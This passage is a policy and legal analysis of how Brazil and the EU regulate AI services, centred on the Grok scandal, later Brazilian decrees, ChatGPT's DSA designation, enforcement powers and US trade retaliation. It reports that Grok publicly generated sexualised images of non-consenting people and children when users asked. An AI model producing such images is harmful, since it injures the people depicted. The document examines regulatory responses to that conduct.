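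The new wording still covers a network of automated accounts that spreads a fraud to thousands of people, and those accounts may well use a language model to write their posts. It probably does not cover a chatbot that gives one user a false answer, because the chatbot has not spread anything.

The deletion does not exempt chatbot companies from liability. The teacher can no longer use the deleted text to argue for a presumption of fault, but that text was also the company's best evidence that the Court regarded chatbots as intermediaries. If the thesis does not cover a chatbot's answers, neither does what remains of Article 19, so ordinary liability law applies and the company cannot insist on a court order.

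### What Grok produced

xAI had built Grok into X, the social network, where users could ask it questions in public posts. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, large numbers of them asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results for anyone to see.

Estimates of the scale vary widely, but even the lowest indicates that the system's safeguards did not work. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, or at least roughly 150 a minute. Brazil's ANPD cited a press estimate of one a minute over 24 hours. The two figures probably measure different things, since an image can be sexualised without showing nudity or being made against someone's will. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child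 sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. That figure is an estimate, not a minimum, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate produced it by classifying a sample of Grok's images and scaling up the result.

X then announced that it had blocked Grok from making such images of real people, but only where they were illegal. Indonesia had already become the first country to block Grok entirely, according to TRT World.

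### How Brazil's authorities built their case

On 14 January 2026 Erika Hilton, a federal deputy, complained to the ANPD. The consumer group IDEC, the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana and the president's communications office did the same within days. ANPD staff were already testing free versions of Grok, using pictures of a colleague and none of children. In one early test they asked for explicit images of a named person without uploading a photograph. Grok produced the images but blurred them and blocked the download.

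In a technical note, the ANPD (2026) argued that an artificial image of an identifiable person is that person's data, so making the image is data processing and needs a legal basis. People who post a holiday photograph have not agreed to its use for pornography. This reasoning also protects people who have never had an account on X, because someone else may have posted their picture.

The note is less secure on whether the images are sensitive data. It says that artificial images are sensitive if making them involves biometric data, but later treats the Grok images as sensitive without showing that biometric data were used. *The Grok case in Brazil*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, raises the question of whether artificial images now count as biometric data. The case against X does not depend on the answer, since using a holiday photograph for pornography breaks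 the law's purpose rule either way.

On authorship, the ANPD accepted that the user takes the initiative. But it said that the harmful result comes about only because X's system processes the data, and that X had deliberately built the system into its network, so X could not call itself neutral.

On 20 January, the federal prosecutors (MPF) and the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) joined the agency (ANPD) in a formal recommendation to X. The three bodies went further than the technical note and called X a "co-author" of the images, because users and its AI tool had made them together. They therefore thought it highly questionable that Article 19 could protect the company at all. In case a court disagreed, they also relied on the thesis, whose duty of care covers crimes against women and children. Either argument leads to liability, but a court could not accept both for the same image,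 because the duty of care concerns other people's content.

The consumer secretariat avoided the problem by arguing that X supplies a service, that Grok is part of it, and that the Consumer Code requires suppliers to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. X's rules had banned sexual images made without consent since 2019, and the three bodies argued that tolerating them despite the ban could amount to misleading advertising.

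They gave X until 27 January to confirm that it had stopped Grok from making such images, and 30 days to set up procedures for finding and deleting the ones still online. They also asked for monthly reports and a data protection impact assessment. The recommendation was not binding, but they warned that ignoring it could lead to penalties or a lawsuit.

On 11 February the ANPD, Senacon and federal prosecutors found that X had replied without sending evidence that its measures worked, and that Grok still produced sexualised images of children and of non-consenting adults in preliminary tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to fix every version of Grok at once and to document the changes within five business days. The prosecutors required monthly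 figures on deleted posts and suspended accounts. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case ends with these orders, which threatened fines but did not impose any.

The authorities therefore acted quickly under existing laws, but they have not given victims a ruling on authorship. A court would have to decide that in a claim for damages. So far, only the prosecutors and two agencies have taken the "co-author" position.

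### The European investigations

The European Commission asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, including about antisemitic posts Grok made that summer, according to IT-Online. In December it fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other failings, such as poor advertising transparency.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The other is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching functions with a critical effect on those risks. The legal basis is mainly Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA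 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

Under these articles, the Commission does not need to decide whether a user or a machine produced the illegal picture, because a very large platform must assess risks from the design of its service and from "related systems", including algorithms. Victims cannot get compensation through the proceedings, but they can complain to the national DSA regulator or claim damages under the GDPR.

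Vergnolle argues that X broke these duties before the scandal began. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it acknowledged that child abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a low risk. The ANPD found something similar in Brazil, where X had said in an earlier inquiry that its safety team considered Grok's overall risks minimal. The safeguards X described in that inquiry covered only text, because Grok could not yet make video or audio.

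Grok comes in three variants, and Vergnolle concludes that each is either part of X's service or a related system. That is plainly right for the Grok account that answers posts on X. The separate Grok app is a harder case because people can use it without opening X, so the company could argue that its risks belong to another service. Vergnolle wants the Commission to forbid platforms from leaving integrated services out of their reports. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, she still described it as undecided.

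Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X's compliance with the GDPR because X's EU headquarters are in Dublin, opened its own inquiry on 17 February 2026, on a legal theory close to the ANPD's. It asked whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data to make the images, and whether X had built in safeguards and assessed the impact beforehand.

### Brazil's decree on intimate images

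Decree 12.976 on online violence against women took effect on 20 July 2026, together with the general platform decree. Decree 12.976 sets separate rules for material that users post and material that a company's own system generates (Diário Oficial da União, *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026*, 2026).

For posted material, the decree supplies the deadlines that the Supreme Court left out:

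- two hours after a notice for intimate content that someone shows without authorisation;
- six hours for other content that is manifestly illegal and attacks women because they are women;
- twenty-four hours for other cases of online violence against women;
- twenty-four hours to decide an appeal against a removal or a refusal.

In the last three cases the ANPD can set different rules. "Intimate content" includes images that AI has made or altered, so a platform cannot refuse to act because a picture is fake. The victim can send the notice, or a lawyer, the police, a prosecutor or a public defender can do so on their behalf. The provider must then mark the file digitally so that its system blocks attempts to upload it again. Providers must also reduce the reach of coordinated attacks on women without waiting for a complaint, giving priority to attacks aimed at politicians, journalists and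 others whose work makes them public figures.

Article 9 forbids application providers from creating or altering intimate content of another person with technology that changes the victim's image or voice. Article 10 requires AI services to detect and block requests for such content, in stages and in proportion to their traffic and risk. These articles apply regardless of whose content the image is, and a company breaks the ban when its system makes the picture, even if nobody posts it.

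The ban does not mention consent, although the word "victim" implies that it does not cover consenting adults. The decree aims to protect women, but the ban refers to any "third party", so a man might be able to rely on it. The ban probably does not cover a pornographic story about a real person, because it applies only to altered images and sound, even though the definition of intimate content includes written text.

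A company could also attack the ban's legal basis. The decree relies on the Marco Civil, and the power the Supreme Court recognised in June 2026 concerns the duties in its ruling. That ruling is about third-party content, whereas Article 9 is about the provider's own output. The government's best reply is that other laws already forbid the conduct. The Criminal Code punishes making a montage that puts someone in a nude or sexual scene, and under the ANPD's reading of the data protection law, the processing would be unlawful even without the decree.

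The ANPD planned its first checks for August to November 2026. Under its operational plan (ANPD, 2026), it would ask Google's and Apple's app stores for download figures and then question the makers of enough apps to cover 95% of downloads in Brazil. It wanted to include the stores themselves because some apps exist only to digitally undress people. Companies would preferably answer "yes" or "no" with a brief explanation, and supporting documents would be optional. Such answers are quick to process, but X's February reply had failed because it came without evidence.

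### Chatbots that children can use

Law 15.211 of September 2025, known as the ECA Digital, protects children and adolescents online. Since March 2026 it has applied to digital products that are aimed at children or that children are likely to use, and the second group includes many general chatbots. Grok's app carried an age rating of 12 when the ANPD checked it in January.

The government's decree on the law, Imprensa Nacional's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), has an article on services that generate content from instructions in ordinary language, including language models and conversational agents. Providers must make clear to children that they are dealing with a machine, prevent it from manipulating their behaviour, assess the risks to their health and safety, and protect their physical and mental development. These duties apply to the service, so a company cannot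 avoid them by arguing that the child wrote the prompt.

The decree's general rules matter especially for companion chatbots. They treat rewards for time spent and excessive notifications as encouraging compulsive use, and they forbid using emotional pressure to push children into decisions against their own interest. If a companion app told a thirteen-year-old who wanted to log off that it would be lonely, a ban under the AI bill would depend on showing that the app's purpose was to exploit the child. The decree covers practices with that "objective or effect", so the effect alone would be enough.

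The ANPD still has to write detailed rules for the article on chatbots. It had powers under this law before the two platform decrees gave it more, so CGI.br considered the agency's new role consistent with its existing one.

### The electoral court's rules for 2026

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes binding rules for each election. Since 2024, these rules have required campaigns to label AI-made content and have banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. For the October 2026 elections, the court also banned new AI-altered images or voices of candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also barred AI services from recommending candidates, even when a user asks.

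That last rule comes closest to treating a chatbot's answer as the company's own act, because it holds even if the user asked for the answer and nobody has notified the company. The rule can be hard to apply. A voter who asks which candidates support lower fuel taxes wants information, but an answer that names only one candidate looks much like a recommendation.

Platforms had to file compliance plans with the court. The plan from X (2026) lists two covered services, its social network and the Grok chatbot. In Europe, X chose what its three risk reports covered and had left Grok out of all of them.

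### Europe's labels and its new ban

The AI Act's rules on chatbot disclosure, labels and machine-readable marks took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A label does little for a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her. Machine-readable marks may help more, since they can show which company's system made the picture and let other platforms detect it.

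The Grok scandal also led to a new ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material, which the Commission had not proposed in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The member states added the ban in March 2026, while the European Parliament was adding its own, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The two sides reached a deal in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026 as part of Article 5 of the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026).

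According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the deal forbids companies to sell systems made for producing such images, or any system without reasonable safety measures to prevent their production. It also bans deployers from using AI to produce them. The rule on safety measures matters most for Grok because it applies whatever a system's purpose, whereas the ban in Brazil's AI bill depends on purpose. The final European text excludes edits that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, such as brightening a beach photograph.

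Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another ban when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. Her objection is persuasive for X, which already had a duty to assess and reduce the risk, but weaker for a small app that undresses people in uploaded photos and sends the result back to the user. Such an app is far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, and if it never publishes anything, it may hardly count as a platform. The ban covers that app too, but not the private person who uses it, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A separate 2024 directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

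### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

Under the DSA's definition, a search engine must in principle cover the whole web. ChatGPT's web search meets that definition, and OpenAI reported that it has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's total audience is larger, since many conversations don't involve a web search.

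OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of the service each year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data, and other researchers will have a right to publicly accessible data. OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe shortly before the designation, so it will also have to keep a public archive of advertisements.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Someone who asks about chest pain may get an answer based on the model's training alone or on a web search as well, and may not notice the difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. They argue that even if it isn't one, OpenAI must examine how the model's training and its choice of sources affect what users read. OpenAI could reply that the duties cover only the search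 engine the Commission designated. The Grok investigation raises the same question about what counts as a related system, so the Commission's decision on X would be a strong guide for ChatGPT.

Brazil has no equivalent designation. Its rules on intimate images, children and elections apply to ChatGPT because of what it does, and its number of users affects only how strict some duties are. Law 15.211 requires providers to give academic, scientific and journalistic institutions free access to data, but only for research on how the providers' services affect children's rights.

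Designation under the DSA does not settle who is liable for a false answer. The DSA's preamble leaves courts to decide, case by case, whether a search engine has any protection from liability. A service that lists links to other people's pages has a reasonable claim to that protection. But ChatGPT writes its own answer from those pages, and if it told the parent that the music teacher was a thief without support in its sources, no third party would be to blame.

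## Who can enforce these rules against a company abroad?

Most of the companies these laws are meant to restrain, such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and X, have their headquarters in the United States. A Brazilian or European authority can order such a company to pay, but cannot collect the money there on its own. Enforcement depends on what the company has in the authority's jurisdiction, such as an office, bank accounts, or customers it does not want to lose.

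### The ANPD's growing remit

The ANPD had about 50 people in 2021 and could have more than 400 in 2026, according to *Cronologia* (Palhares and Villela, 2026), a law firm's timeline of the agency. It started as a data protection authority inside the president's office and became a separate body in 2022. In September 2025 the government put it in charge of supervising the new law on children online and turned it into a regulatory agency. Congress confirmed that status in February 2026, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*. The platform decree of May 2026 then added the duties of application providers to what the agency supervises.

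The figure of 400 is a maximum. ANPD told a committee of the Chamber of Deputies that it had 218 people in September 2025, including contractors and interns. A selection that year allowed it to hire up to 213 temporary staff. Congress also created 200 permanent specialist posts, which the agency still had to fill. The same staff must cover personal data across the whole economy, children's products and online platforms, and would take on much of AI if the bill passed.

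The fines issued by Brazil's data protection agency have been small. The first, in July 2023, was R$14,400 against Telekall, a small telemarketing company. The agency's orders to stop using data have mattered more, because the data protection law lets it suspend an activity during an investigation.

### What the AI bill would add

Under the AI bill and the government's companion bill, sector regulators would enforce the rules in their own markets, and the ANPD would enforce them everywhere else. The central bank would probably handle a lender's credit program and the health regulator a diagnostic tool. A CV-screening program has no obvious sector regulator, so it would probably fall to the ANPD.

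The companion bill, which Marques Junior reproduces, would allow the regulators to order audits, demand an impact assessment, receive anonymous complaints and settle cases by agreement. They could also designate general-purpose models on the market as having "material relevance". The AI bill uses "systemic risk" instead, and Congress would have to decide how the two terms relate.

The companion bill is weaker on access to models. Its express power to ask how a system was trained covers only public bodies that develop or use high-risk AI. Its audit power covers applications that are high-risk or have significant legal effects, and does not mention the underlying models. The competition authority, Cade, could order developers to open their training and test data for high-risk systems, but only to investigate concrete signs of anti-competitive conduct. The ANPD could argue that its general power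 to inspect includes testing a model. A foreign developer would reply that Congress listed the inspection powers and did not include model testing.

### Courts that individuals and prosecutors can use

A Brazilian victim can sue without waiting for a regulator. Small claims courts hear cases worth up to 40 times the monthly minimum wage, about R$65,000 in 2026, and claimants need no lawyer for claims up to half that amount. The person impersonated on Facebook, whose case reached the Supreme Court, first sued in a small claims court. The buyer who lost R$5,000 to an advertisement with a faked doctor could also sue there.

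Prosecutors, public defenders and established associations can bring a public civil action, a collective lawsuit created by a 1985 law. A single judgment can protect everyone affected, and the court can award collective moral damages, which go to a public fund. In July 2024 federal prosecutors and the consumer group IDEC brought such an action against WhatsApp over its 2021 privacy policy and asked for about R$1.7 billion. The amount they sought is roughly 35 times the highest fine the ANPD could impose for one violation.

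The Code of Civil Procedure lets Brazilian judges hear these cases when the harmful act happened in Brazil or the consumer lives there, wherever the company is based. Collecting is harder if the company has no assets in Brazil. American state laws on recognising foreign judgments generally exclude fines and penalties. A 2010 US federal law also bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments made under laws that protect speech less than American law does, unless the defendant would have lost under American law too.

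EU law has a similar collective route. Consumer organisations approved by a member state can sue on behalf of groups of consumers over breaches of the DSA or the AI Act, or over defective products.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint independent experts to test them, and require access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can then order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

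National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as CV-screening programs. Member states had to name these authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The AI Office can also supervise systems that a company builds on its own model, including many chatbots.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. It had initially set aside about €46.5 million for the Office, mostly from existing programmes. Only some of the staff work on enforcement, because the Office also promotes AI research and industry. The ANPD has more staff than the AI Office, but the AI Office's staff concentrate on AI. For the DSA, the Commission also charges the largest platforms a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profits to fund their supervision.

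### Fines on Brazilian revenue and fines on world revenue

The two systems calculate fines from different revenue.

| Law | Who imposes the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law (Brazil) | ANPD | 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |
| Law 15.211 on children online (Brazil) | ANPD | 10% of the group's revenue in Brazil, usually read as subject to the same R$50 million cap |
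| AI bill (Brazil, not in force) | ANPD and sector regulators | 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, banned practices | Mainly national authorities | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| DSA, largest services | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |

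Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, of which R$5 billion comes from Brazil, releases a model with systemic risk without assessing it. The Commission could fine it up to €1.5 billion. Brazil's AI bill would allow a fine of up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, or R$100 million, but caps the fine at R$50 million, about €8 million. The European maximum is about 180 times the Brazilian one. A company could decide to release the model even if it expected to pay the Brazilian fine.

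The bill's stronger penalty is suspension, which would let regulators stop a company from developing, supplying or operating a system, temporarily or permanently. Losing the Brazilian market would cost a large developer more than the fine, but suspension would also cut off the Brazilian hospitals and firms that had built products on the model, which gives regulators a reason to hesitate.

Europe's large percentages are also only maximums. The Commission issued the first fine under the DSA in December 2025, charging X €120 million for its misleading blue verification badges, its poor advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. The case took two years, and X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. At that pace, a case the AI Office opened in August 2026 would not end in a fine until 2028.

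### A representative who can pay

The Supreme Court's thesis requires application providers that operate in Brazil to have a seat and a representative there. The representative must be able to answer to courts and authorities, explain how the service moderates content, carry out court orders and pay the provider's fines. Decree 12.975 repeats the main requirement. According to TozziniFreire's *Regulation of digital platforms expands providers’ obligations* (2026), the representative must also be able to explain the platform's profiling and advertising policies.

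The EU requires less. A foreign model developer's authorised representative may be a law firm or a specialist agency. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. It must resign and inform the Office if the developer breaks the rules, but it does not have to pay the developer's fines under the AI Act. Under the DSA, authorities can hold a platform's legal representative liable for the platform's breaches, but the representative need not be an office of the company.

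Fines can be hard to collect from a company that has nothing in Europe. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition built on photographs from the internet, a total of about €95 million. Clearview had no office in the EU, denied that EU law applied to it and did not pay. A representative in the EU that only received mail would not have changed that, but one that had to hold money and answer for the fines might have.

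The Brazilian rule has drawbacks too. Because it gives the authorities someone to punish, a company with an unpopular but lawful service may prefer to leave Brazil. A small foreign forum with a few hundred Brazilian users can hardly set up a local company, though the decree lets the ANPD adjust its enforcement to a provider's size. The rule also may not cover some AI developers. A public chatbot fits the Marco Civil's broad definition of an internet application, but a developer that only sells API access to a Brazilian company could argue that its customer is the application provider.

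### Two months without Meta's AI training

Meta changed its privacy policy on 26 June 2024 so that it could train generative AI on the public posts and photographs of its users in Brazil. On 2 July the ANPD ordered it to stop and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The agency thought Meta had probably relied on an inadequate legal basis, told users too little, made it hard to object, and failed to protect children's data.

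The daily fine alone was too small to worry a company of Meta's size, since it would have taken 1,000 days to reach the R$50 million cap. Meta nevertheless complied with the ANPD's order, and on 17 July it also switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. Switching them off limited its legal risk, but it also put pressure on the ANPD, because people who had been using the tools noticed the effect of the order.

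On 30 August the ANPD lifted the ban in exchange for a compliance plan. Meta would notify users by e-mail and in its apps, provide a simple objection form that people without an account could also use, and exclude the data of users under 18. The ANPD did not make Meta ask for consent, so Meta could still train on the data of adult users who did not object.

Europe got similar terms after a longer delay. Meta had paused the same plan in the EU in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is larger than Brazil's authority and can impose much higher fines. Meta started training there in May 2025, again with a right to object and without minors' accounts. The delay lasted eleven months, compared with two in Brazil.

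### Thirty-nine days without X

The Supreme Court's conflict with X in 2024 was a harder test, because the company refused to obey. Justice Moraes had ordered it to block accounts that he was investigating for spreading disinformation and threatening the authorities. X called the orders censorship, ignored some of them, and closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. On 28 August he gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. When it didn't, he had the service blocked throughout Brazil on 30 August and set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used technical means to get around the block. Five justices, including Moraes, unanimously confirmed the decision on 2 September.

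To collect fines that X still owed, Moraes froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In mid-September he had R$18.35 million transferred from them to the treasury. More than half came from Starlink, which objected that it was a separate company. X then blocked the user accounts as ordered and named a representative. Moraes demanded a further R$10 million because X had briefly come back online in September, and R$300,000 from the representative. X paid, and Moraes lifted the block on the platform on 8 October. The fines came to about R$28.6 million in total.

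That sum, less than €5 million, was a small part of the pressure on X. The company had about 20 million users in Brazil, and rivals such as Bluesky gained millions of them in a few weeks. Musk gave in after 39 days. The EU's fine on X was about 25 times larger, and X challenged it in court.

The block also cut off millions of users who had broken no law. One judge made most of the decisions while also leading the underlying investigation. The DSA allows a similar block only as a last resort. A regulator must ask a court for it, and the breach must be continuing, cause serious harm and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Such a block normally lasts four weeks, and refusing to appoint a representative would not by itself justify one.

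Moraes treated X much as the Court had treated other platforms. Just Security, an American law and policy site, describes the consistent use of fines and service blocks to force platforms to comply, whether the content concerned violence or electoral disinformation. In February 2025 Moraes blocked Rumble, a video site that had no representative in Brazil. The thesis the Court adopted four months later required providers in general to have a local representative.

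### The American tariffs

The dispute with X soon became a trade complaint. Global Voices' *Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s interests* (2025) recounts that in October 2024 a technology lobby group sent the US government a report criticising the suspension of X and Brazil's data protection law. On 9 July 2025 President Trump threatened Brazil with 50% tariffs. Public Citizen's *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* lists the three reasons he gave: a supposed trade deficit, the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for an attempted coup, and the Supreme Court's rulings on platform liability. The United States has sold Brazil more goods than it has bought every year since 2008.

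A 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods took effect that August. Washington also imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted in December. The tariffs lost their legal basis in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court rejected the use of emergency powers to impose them.

By then a slower procedure had begun under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) lists the Brazilian court's platform ruling as its first example of such a practice. USTR expected the ruling to lead platforms to remove posts preventively and to expose American companies to losses.

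The resulting finding was narrower. On 1 June 2026, USTR (2026) objected to secret court orders that required American platforms to remove political content and suspend profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide, without telling the account holders. It also objected to the fines, the restrictions on companies' assets and the closure of at least one site. The finding also covered Pix, Brazil's public payment system, and five other subjects, including ethanol and deforestation. But the office declined to make a finding "at this time" on the platform ruling itself or on Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad, as the Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) pointed out.

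Brazil argued that its rules apply to domestic and foreign companies alike, and that penalties for disobeying a judge are normal in any country. It said the secrecy protected investigations, and that the orders to X were meant to protect a police inquiry while people used the platform to publish officers' personal data and threaten their families. The argument about equal treatment is strong, because American companies run most of the large platforms and so attract most of the disputes. Brazil has a weaker case for orders that remove a US resident's posts worldwide, because an inquiry would rarely need them removed outside Brazil.

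On 15 July 2026 the United States imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. USTR head Jamieson Greer complained that Brazil was "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026). The tariff took effect on 22 July and exempted beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy products, among others (Greenberg Traurig, *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil*, 2026).

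The dispute was still escalating on 25 November 2026, when the office proposed a further 10% tariff on finished aircraft and a special duty on sugar. Greer said the measures were intended "to help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). The sugar duty would be between US$0.44 and US$0.60 for each kilogram imported above the quota, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026). Aircraft are among Brazil's most valuable industrial exports to the United States, so the proposal would remove a large part of the earlier relief.

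Brazil's government replied that the proposed U.S. tariffs were meant to make it change its rules on Pix and digital commerce, and that it would not yield. It said Washington had promised in August to send terms for a trade agreement but had not done so. Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reports that Brazil kept open the options of a World Trade Organization case and reciprocal measures. The public can comment on the proposal until 30 December, and the hearing is on 14 January 2027.

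So far the tariffs have not made Brazil withdraw its platform rules. The Supreme Court settled the thesis sixteen days after the American finding, and the platform decree took effect five days after the announcement of the 25% tariff. The pressure may still affect how firmly the ANPD uses its new powers, and fear of retaliation may be one reason the AI bill has not advanced, but the evidence does not show that.

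### Washington and the EU

The EU has faced the same complaints but has more bargaining power. In a joint statement of August 2025, the United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that the DSA was not up for negotiation. But the Financial Times had reported in July that the Commission was delaying its decision on X until the trade talks became clearer, and it did not fine X until December.

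The US Trade Representative responded to the fine by threatening fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI among the possible targets. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which produced one of the estimates of Grok's output.

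By the end of 2025, the United States had threatened the EU over its digital rules and punished individuals. It had done the same to Brazil and also imposed tariffs. The difference is partly due to the trial of Bolsonaro, which had no European equivalent. Another reason is that the EU buys far more American goods and services than Brazil does and has a 2023 law that allows it to retaliate against economic coercion. Brazil passed its own reciprocity law in April 2025, but it has less trade to restrict.

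### The digital markets bill

On 3 December 2026, eight days after the American proposal on aircraft and sugar, the Chamber of Deputies finished passing a government bill on competition in digital markets, Bill 4675/2025, and sent it to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the bill would create a unit in Cade to investigate the largest digital companies and propose special obligations for them, and Cade's tribunal would make the final decision.

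*Unpacking Brazil’s Latest Effort to Regulate Digital Markets*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, analyses the digital markets bill as the government proposed it. That bill's penalties went further than those of the AI bill. Cade could designate groups with revenue above R$5 billion in Brazil or R$50 billion worldwide. Fines would range from 0.1% to 20% of revenue in the line of business concerned, with daily penalties for failing to keep an office in Brazil. CSIS also warned that going ahead with the bill could bring American retaliation.

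The deputies rejected several attempts to weaken the text. One amendment would have given Congress the final decision on which companies to designate. Another would have limited a designation to the company under investigation instead of its whole group, making it easier for a foreign parent to avoid the obligations placed on its Brazilian subsidiary.

The vote is good evidence that a majority in the Chamber will regulate large technology companies despite their lobbying and Washington's threats. Leitão's column had blamed the bill's repeated postponement on the deputies aligned with those companies. The vote is weaker evidence about AI, because a competition law has supporters among the Brazilian firms that pay for app stores and advertising, and it avoids the dispute over speech. Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* quotes the Chamber's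 president as stressing that the text expressly forbids any interference in content moderation or freedom of expression. The AI bill has a similar clause in Article 77, but its copyright chapter and high-risk duties also affect Brazilian companies.

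## What follows for holding frontier AI companies to account in the Global South?

Most governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia cannot inspect the laboratories that build the AI their citizens use, or question the engineers who decided to release it. Some countries are building their own models. In February 2026, Chile led the launch of Latam-GPT, which Deslandes (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes as the first open-source language model trained on data from Latin America. But most governments in these regions depend on foreign companies for the most capable models, and can act only where those companies sell a service, collect data, put up a building or cause harm.

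### The levers such a country has

| Lever | What Brazil has used | What it only proposes or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Blocking a service; stopping a company from using data | Suspension of an AI system, under the AI bill |
| Local representation | A duty on application providers | A clear duty on developers that sell only API access |
| Liability suits | Consumer Code, Civil Code and collective actions | Mandatory reversal of the burden of proof, under the AI bill |
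| Data rules | ANPD orders on Meta's training data and Grok's images | An express right to keep personal data out of AI training |
| Public purchasing | Conditions on the language models that courts use | A general safety test for models that federal bodies buy |
| Data centres | Tax relief tied to energy use and investment, since lapsed | Conditions on the models that run in them |
| Testing before release | Nothing | Tests that developers run and document themselves, under the AI bill |

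The threat of losing customers is the strongest of these forms of pressure. It worked for Brazil against X and, for a time, against Meta, and it has worked for smaller economies too. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. But the threat works only against a hosted service. After Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, anyone could still download the model's weights and run them privately.

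Brazil has used data rules more than any other tool against AI developers. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) argues that these rules are not enough, because X, LinkedIn and Meta all began training on users' data by default after changing their terms. Users could object in theory, but the organisation describes the practical obstacles as insurmountable. It asked the Chamber to include a right to object to AI training in the bill's list of rights. This would help the ANPD, which now has to argue from general privacy principles each time a company changes its terms.

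A government is also a large customer, so it can set conditions for AI companies through its contracts. In March 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts' administration, adopted rules on the language models that judges and their staff may use, including limits on what suppliers may do with court data. A health ministry could set similar conditions, and a supplier that refused them would lose the contract without anyone having to prove that it broke the law.

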